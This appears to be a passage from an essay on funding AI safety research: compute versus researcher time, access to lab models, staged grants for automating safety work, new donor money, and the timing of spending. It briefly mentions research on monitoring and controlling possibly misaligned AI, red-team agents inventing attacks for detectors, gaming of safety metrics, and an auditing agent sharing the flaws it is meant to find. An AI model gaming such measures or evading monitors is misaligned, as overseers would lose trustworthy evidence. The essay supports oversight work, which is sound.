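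A lag in access may hurt outside researchers most by delaying their study of some failures, rather than by making their work less efficient. If a new kind of failure first appears in the most capable models, an outside group that needs the weights to study it has to wait until an open-weight model is capable enough to fail in the same way, however much money or however many chips the group has.

### Early access and independence

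Labs could shorten the delay before outside safety researchers get new models by giving them early access, and could make large projects affordable by selling them agents at cost. Early access would let outsiders find problems before customers do. It would not give safety research a lead over capabilities research, because a lab's capabilities teams already have the model. It would also give more people access to a model that the lab may not have finished securing, which is a fair reason to start with a few trusted organizations.

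A researcher who relies on a lab for access or tokens may find it awkward to criticize that lab. METR says openly that AI companies have given it both, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. That doesn't mean METR has softened any of its findings. Its report on Anthropic helped Cotra argue that Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, although Anthropic decided how much of the evidence outsiders could read.

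Suppliers can also influence which projects happen. Anthropic's rules for science credits let the company choose recipients at its sole discretion. The discounted seats are open to a limited number of groups and last a year, so a lab that builds its work around them may face a much larger bill in the second year. Governments can interrupt supply too. In the summer of 2026, a DIGIT headline announced the return of Claude Fable 5 after officials reversed an export control.

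Groups with smaller budgets depend more on free credits. Anthropic's maximum of $50,000 in credits is worth about three-quarters of the smallest typical Alignment Project grant but less than 4% of the largest. A well-funded group can turn the credits down and pay the retail price, but a small group that did so would have to give up most of its agents.

An outside group that pays full price for access can still depend on the model it is studying. If it uses Claude to look for flaws in Claude, the agent may share the flaws it is supposed to find. The group can reduce this risk by using a competitor's model or an open-weight one. In the illustration above, switching from the best closed agents to the best open-weight ones doubles the chip time, which is reasonable for a second opinion on an important result.

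Pooled funds weaken the tie between donor and researcher. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all support the Alignment Project, but the institute runs the selection with outside expert reviewers, and OpenAI says its money does not influence the process. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, so the fund would survive if OpenAI pulled out. A fund like this can pay for agents and rent chips from almost anyone, but only the company that owns a model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra can give a researcher permission to retrain it.

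## What funders can do before and during the shift

An outside group that doesn't want to depend on a lab needs someone else to pay for its agents, chips and salaries. One such funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization formed by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has to decide how to split its next dollar between compute and people's time. Much richer donors may soon face the same choice.

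### What funders pay for now

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training and recruiting new researchers. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the figure rose to $351 million in 2025 and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. The organization committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

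Some of the increase goes to compute. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan for larger compute budgets and higher salaries, but the totals don't show how much goes to each. Most of the grants it describes build up organizations. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab known for work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. A $10 million grant will help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

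Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Coefficient Giving is about to commit a billion dollars in a year and can afford chips, so its account supports premise 1, that researcher time limits safety progress. The account is weaker evidence against buying compute, because funders only see the projects that people propose. Hobbhahn suspects that people with very large compute projects in mind don't apply because they assume nobody would fund them.

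The $160 million grant to Resolution, a nonprofit that wants to automate alignment theory, is the closest thing so far to a large bet on automation. Resolution gets $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. It plans to buy tokens for agents and chips for small and medium experiments, but it doesn't plan any large training runs. It also promises salaries well above the usual level at nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the shares that frontier labs give their staff.

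Staff will probably account for a large part of this spending. If Resolution grew to 80 people, the top of its planned range, and each cost $500,000 a year including overhead, two years at that size would cost $80 million, or half the grant. The $500,000 is a guess, but the total would have to be far too high for staff to be a minor expense, even at an organization that intends to turn compute into alignment progress.

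### Staged grants for automated research

Hobbhahn goes much further in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*. He proposes that funders publicly promise to pay for automated safety work at scale if a team can first show that more money produces more safety. His example has three stages.

| Stage | Total | Compute | Salaries and other costs | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Show that the method scales | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | 60% |
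| 2. Scale it up | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | 71% |
| 3. Run it at full size | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | 93% |

A team submits a sketch of its pipeline, then agrees with the funder on what evidence would justify the next grant. By default, this is a graph of some measure of safety against money spent on the pipeline. The measure could be the number of seriously misaligned "features" that an interpretability pipeline finds inside a model, as long as a human expert would agree that they are serious and distinct. The team advances to the next stage if the measure rises with spending and both sides are convinced that the team hasn't gamed it. To reach the third stage, the team might have to add four more points to the graph with little or no sign of diminishing returns.

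The second and third grants could be only a few months apart. A team that gets through all three has to publish its work in enough detail for others to use it. The team might then help labs adopt the method or try to scale it to $1 billion.

This structure limits what a funder loses on bad ideas. Suppose a funder makes 20 first-stage grants, promotes five of the teams, and then promotes one of those five. It would spend $278 million in all, $210 million of it on compute, and each of the 15 early failures would cost only $5 million. Limiting losses this way may also make funders less hesitant. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Cotra, Rob Wiblin imagined a foundation that delays for a long time because it fears spending $10 billion with nothing to show for it, which Cotra found entirely plausible.

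The grants would also test whether compute can replace researchers. Between the first stage and the third, spending on compute grows 33-fold, while spending on everything else grows fourfold. The CES formula can give a rough estimate of the effect on results, treating people as one input and all compute as the other, and assuming that the best split at the first stage is 40% for people and 60% for compute. By the third stage, total spending would have grown 21.6-fold. Results would have grown 8.5-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, 14.3-fold if it is 1, and 18.2-fold if it is 2. They would grow as fast as spending only if compute were a perfect substitute for people.

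A funder learns much less from the second stage. Total spending grows 2.8-fold, and results grow between 2.6-fold and 2.8-fold at all three elasticities, because the team doubles as the budget grows. A funder who looked only at results per dollar could approve the $108 million grant and then learn that the team needed more people. All the points on the graph should therefore come from teams of the same size. If the team stays fixed while its compute rises from $3 million to $10 million, results grow 1.7-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.2-fold at 2, a difference that a good measure could detect.

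Hobbhahn thinks the best candidates for such grants are monitoring and control, the use of AI systems and other safeguards to catch or prevent misbehavior by an AI. One team of agents can invent attacks while another learns to detect them, and most of the smaller problems can be scored. His group, Apollo Research, has had good early results from planting artificial failures in real-world data, which he thinks could produce millions of examples. Apollo is also building a monitoring product, so he isn't neutral on this area. He expects more trouble with tests of how models tend to behave, because somebody has to judge whether each test is realistic. He expects many grants for conceptual research to fail at the first stage, but he still wants people to try.

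The proposal best suits work that can be graded by its outcome, where the evidence for automation is already strong. Funders would spend the most where a good measure already exists, and a first-stage grant could pay for building one elsewhere.

### Objections to large automation grants

A team that gets more money for raising a number may find ways to raise it that don't make anything safer. Hobbhahn concedes that this could happen, but replies that funders should look for measures that are harder to game, and that if a program's measures always end up gamed, the funder has learned to stop that program. This works only if someone notices the gaming, and although it is a good answer for a $5 million grant, it is an expensive way to learn at $108 million.

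A commenter on *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* also questions the example measure. A well-aligned model has to recognize terrible behavior to avoid it, so it will presumably have internal features for such behavior. A pipeline could then find more and more of these features without finding any misalignment. The commenter also argues that because $100 million is a large share of the field's money, success on the measure should solve a real share of the problem. That sum is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

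Funders can make gaming harder by using a test that the grantee never sees, as Chen and colleagues did with their agents. A funder could pay a separate group to write a new hidden test for each stage. If these tests took 5% of the third grant, they would cost $5.4 million, which seems a reasonable price for finding out whether the other $100 million led to any real progress.

Hidden benchmarks are not enough, though. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* notes that its benchmarks and audits only approximate the misalignment that would matter in a deployed model. It also checked for damage to only three abilities (math, college-level knowledge and following instructions), so its fixes may have harmed others. Hobbhahn leaves real-world use until after the $108 million grant. It would be safer to try the method on a model close to deployment before that grant,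 even if this means persuading a lab to help a year earlier.

A second objection is that the work may speed up capabilities research. Hobbhahn worries about this mainly for conceptual research, since an agent that gets better at vague safety questions will probably get better at vague capabilities questions too. He replies that somebody will have to do this work anyway, because most AI companies' plans for aligning superintelligence depend on automated research. He also argues that some gains should be specific to safety, much as extra training in cybersecurity improves a model that already codes well. He wants grantees to be careful about what they publish and to shut the project down if it helps capabilities more than alignment.

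The first reply is weak. If labs will do the work anyway, a funder's money does little good as well as little harm, and would be better spent on something the labs won't do. The second reply is more convincing for monitoring than for general reasoning. Asking grantees to publish everything also conflicts with asking them to hold back dangerous insights, so the funder would need to settle before the first payment who will decide what to withhold.

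Another commenter on Hobbhahn's post objects to the size of the grants, fearing that a few well-funded organizations would each raise their own measure of safety in isolation. The commenter would rather see small teams collaborate openly with academics, labs and independent researchers. *What research commons can learn from UBI* makes a related argument for shared resources. It says serious safety research lacks easy access to resources such as the right hardware, properly licensed datasets and models too expensive for one group to train, and that providing these directly would save researchers and grant committees a lot of time.

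Hobbhahn's publication rule would let other groups reuse a pipeline once the grant ends, but it doesn't help during the grant, when each team could learn from the others' failures. A funder could require teams to share results monthly, or pool the chips as the shared compute schemes already do. Pooling everything could backfire, though, because agents in large teams tend to copy one another. Several independent teams that publish often are probably better than one giant project or one giant shared pool. But someone would have to give one team the money to test whether a method still works in a $100 million experiment, because a shared pool can't easily run one that large.

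Grantmakers' time is scarce too. A commenter points out that if Coefficient Giving is short of grant evaluators, automation grants will take their attention away from other areas. One $108 million grant might take less evaluation than fifty grants of $2 million, but the staged version requires an experienced researcher to inspect graphs from 20 teams and decide whether to believe them. The funder would be competing with its own grantees to hire that researcher.

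### Money that may arrive soon

In his post, Hobbhahn asks funders to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years. Coefficient Giving alone could reach the bottom of that range in 2026, and two much larger sources of money have appeared.

One funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its shares in the company and rights to more were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, but it gave away only about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is 0.025% of its assets. Its giving has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and has paid out several hundred million. It is unclear how much of this will reach alignment researchers. One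 of the foundation's three initial programs, AI Resilience, supports technical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks, and another funds life sciences.

The other source is Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, puts the company's charitable commitments at about $144 billion at the share price of November 23. About $74 billion of that is in a Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic owns and which has announced no timetable for giving money away. The rest is shares that employees have pledged and the company's matching contributions. Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but according to the company's filing, these pledges are not legally binding.

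If 1% of the $144 billion went to AI safety, it would provide $1.4 billion, more than the $1 billion mark that Coefficient Giving expects to pass in 2026. But little of the money can be donated yet, because many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Those who put shares in a donor-advised fund, an account for future donations, face no deadline for passing the money on. Charities in other fields, from global health to animal welfare, also hope to receive some of the money. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, warns that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

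*From a grants economy to a gifts economy* is even more pessimistic, arguing that the field couldn't use a flood of money even with a thousand times as many grantmakers, because it lacks the talent and ideas. It adds that automated research might one day fill the gap, and that its experiments might then require all the money. The new donors therefore have a strong interest in whether compute can stand in for researchers. If it can, they can spend billions fairly quickly, but otherwise most of the money will have to wait until the field has more people to use it.

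Safety groups shouldn't spend any of this money before it arrives. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable foundation collapsed too. Cotra recalls hundreds of people whose promised grants had fallen through or were at risk. She made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks, though she had hardly made a grant before. Anthropic is a very different company, but its shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, and a group that hires staff because it has been pledged shares risks those shares losing value before it gets the money.

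### Saving money or spending it now

If agents keep improving, a dollar spent on them next year will buy more research than a dollar spent today. A patient funder might therefore save its money until agents are better.

*TasteVal* found that models' research efficiency has doubled every three months lately, compared with every 14 months before that. If chips and agents cost the same next year, a funder who waits a year would get roughly 16 times as much research per dollar at the recent rate, or 1.8 times as much at the earlier one.

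The funder also has to consider that research done next year may come too late to influence the systems it is about. Waiting a year for 16 times as much research is a good bet unless the chance of being too late is above 94%, or above 45% if waiting yields 1.8 times as much.

Those figures assume that compute is the only cost. In the earlier example of a checked result, the agents' work cost $225 and a researcher's checking cost $600. If agents become 16 times as efficient, their work costs $14 but the checking still costs $600, so the total falls only from $825 to $614. The table compares the two cases.

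| Type of work | Efficiency doubles every | Research per dollar after waiting a year | Spend now if the chance of being too late is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is the only cost | 3 months | 16x | 94% |
| Compute is the only cost | 14 months | 1.8x | 45% |
| People check every result | 3 months | 1.3x | 26% |
| People check every result | 14 months | 1.1x | 12% |

The case for saving money is strong only where people do very little of the work. A funder who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that next year will be too late should save money for searches that a computer can score, but should immediately fund work that people have to check.

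Prices may also change. If a surge in demand doubled the cost of chips and agents over the year, the gain at the fast rate would fall from 16x to 8x, and at the slow rate a dollar would buy about 10% less research than today. The quality of models' final results has also improved much more slowly than their efficiency. But for a problem that today's agents can't solve, waiting for better ones could bring a larger gain than any of these estimates.

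Saving money to spend on agents later doesn't remove the need to do some research in sequence. Cotra points out that a deep theoretical problem may need several insights, each of which builds on the last. A hundred agents might find the first insight sooner, but they can't look for the second until they have it. A funder that saves for three years and then spends it all on agents in one month may get many versions of the first insight.

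A third option is to spend a little now on preparation and save the rest. A funder with $10 million could save it all for a year and then buy compute. Alternatively, it could spend $2 million now on hiring a team, choosing measures and setting up software, and save the other $8 million for compute. Either way, the funder buys compute on the same day at the same price, so the comparison doesn't depend on how fast agents improve. The second plan is better if preparation makes each dollar of compute more than 25% more useful.

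That seems a low bar, because a better choice of measures can make far more than a 25% difference. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method barely helped on a second benchmark. A funder can be very unsure about how fast AI will improve and still be fairly confident that it should pay for preparation.

### What takes a long time to build

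Coefficient Giving argues for spending quickly because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years and because it expects a wave of new donors. Organizations need time to hire, expand and plan, so it considers money today more valuable than money in two years. A group that grows now should also be able to make good use of money that comes later.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, makes the same point about automated alignment research. Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper says this expectation relies on what it calls the "big" version of the plan to automate alignment, which assumes that only the ability of AI models limits alignment research. If so, research would automatically speed up as models became more dangerous.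 The paper calls this a critical error, arguing that progress depends on institutional capacity, which people have to build, and that the main barriers are structural.

This argument is about a period that hasn't happened yet, so it is untested. But OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the compute it had been promised, a structural barrier that a smarter model would not have removed. Timing also matters a great deal if the forecasters are right about the critical period. An organization that needs six months to hire staff, sign contracts and get its agents running would miss half of a 12-month period and all of a 6-month one.

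The objection is that better agents might build much of the capacity themselves. They can already write research software, and a future model might set up in a day what now takes a team months. A comment on *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* advises researchers to adapt their code, workflows and plans anyway, because automation may quickly make impossible research directions trivial. Of these, the code is most likely to go out of date. Benchmarks go out of date too, but a team that knows how to build the next one stays useful for longer.

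Cotra's rule is to work now on whatever AI systems will be comparatively worst at during the critical period. Those systems will think faster than people and understand the situation better than anyone does today, but people can start now on things that take a long time, such as building physical infrastructure for pandemic defense or making the public familiar with an idea like a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down. Alignment research also needs things that take a long time to develop, including trust between a lab and an outside group, legal agreements about access, and experienced reviewers.

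Funders' own procedures can also be slow. When Wiblin recorded the interview in October 2025, Cotra was a senior advisor at Coefficient Giving. She described proposals passing through two to four layers of staff before approval, a process nobody would trust with a billion-dollar decision about automated research. She worried most that AI might become excellent at mathematics or technical safety research while remaining bad at grantmaking. A foundation's staff would then not learn from direct experience that it was time to spend heavily.

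Coefficient Giving has since changed some of this. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the main investigator. The grant to Resolution took six weeks from the first conversation, and the one to Tsimerman's institute took 12 days. Both grants were bets on mathematics, which fits another of Cotra's suggestions, that funders consider moving their technical grants toward mathematical research if AI turned out to be really good at it.

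She also wanted foundations to track grants for AI labor separately and check regularly whether their share of total grants was rising as fast as AI's abilities. This is easy to do and would show whether a funder's spending matches its beliefs. A foundation that expects agents to do most research by 2028 but spends 2% of its grant money on them should either change its budget or admit that it doesn't expect this.

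### Where the next dollar should go

**Salaries.** Money for experienced researchers is well spent whether or not compute can replace most research labor in the next few years. If it can't, these researchers remain the bottleneck, and if it can, somebody still has to choose the agents' problems for some time. Africa argues that as execution gets cheaper, the return on senior researchers with good judgment rises sharply, and that the field should stop funding capacity for implementation. The first claim is convincing, but the second goes too far for experiments on frontier models and for projects where agents still fail. Even so, a funder should think hard before paying for a five-year program that mainly hires people to write experiment code.

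Funders face a harder choice about training new researchers, because today's senior researchers learned by running experiments as juniors. Few people who start now will become experts in time if the critical period is two years away, but if it is ten years away, cutting training would deprive the field of judgment that is already scarce. Programs can hedge by having fellows design measures and find errors in agents' work instead of doing routine coding, because those skills stay useful in more scenarios. Nobody knows yet whether people can develop good judgment without doing the routine work first.

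**Evaluation design** is the option whose value depends least on whether compute or researchers turn out to be the limit. Human researchers need good measures too, and compute is hard to use productively without them. It is also cheap compared with a large compute grant. At $150 an hour, a full-time designer costs about $300,000 a year, the price of roughly 17 runs like Wen and colleagues' main experiment. If the designer's work allows a field to run hundreds of useful searches, the salary is a small part of the total cost. If agents learn to design good measures themselves, the funder will have overpaid for a few years, which is a tolerable loss.

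A funder could pay for a standing group of reviewers from different research traditions, so that they don't all share the same assumptions. If agents produce far more research, people will need to check more of it, including the safety assessments that worry Bowkis and colleagues. If agents disappoint, the same reviewers can examine the safety claims that labs make about their models. Paying the grantee's own staff to do the review is simpler, but they have a reason to want the next stage of funding.

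**Compute reserves** lose the most value if the argument fails, so their form matters. Prepaid credits for one company's models may be useless to a funder that changes its mind. Cotra suggests investments that rise with the price of compute. In the extreme case, a foundation could buy chips, rent them to businesses for now, and switch them to safety research when agents are good enough. But chips lose value as better ones appear, and the foundation would still need a lab's permission to run the best models on them.

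An easier hedge is to hold shares in Nvidia or other companies that profit from AI. If the price of compute and the value of the shares both double, the shares will buy as much compute as before. If agents disappoint and the shares fall, the funder can still sell them to pay salaries. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund already have this hedge because nearly all of their reported wealth is in AI shares. They have rather too much of it, since a crash in AI stocks would cut their giving at the same time as the pledges of everyone else who got rich from AI. They might do well to sell some shares and use the cash to fund long commitments to people.

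**Negotiated access.** Money and chips won't help an outside group if the leading lab stops selling its best models. Cotra expects access to be fairly open early in the critical period, because the leading companies would be about a month apart and would need the revenue. She is much less sure about later. If AI speeds up its own development, the leader could pull ahead, keep its best system private and use the compute itself. Even a company that kept selling might charge more than any foundation could pay.

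A funder has the most bargaining power while labs still compete for customers. It could ask for a guaranteed amount of agent time at a fixed price, access to new models on the day of release, and terms for running them on other chips. Funders might get better terms by buying together. Such a contract is worth having even if agents never replace researchers, because safety researchers need access to the models they study. It could still fail when it is needed most, since a government may block the sale or a company may decide that breaking the contract is cheaper than keeping it.

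Funders can start buying more compute before it is clear whether compute or researchers limit AI safety work. They can raise compute's share of a project's budget whenever results on a hidden test keep improving while the team stays the same size. When new results go unread, funders should stop raising that share and spend any additional money on a reviewer.
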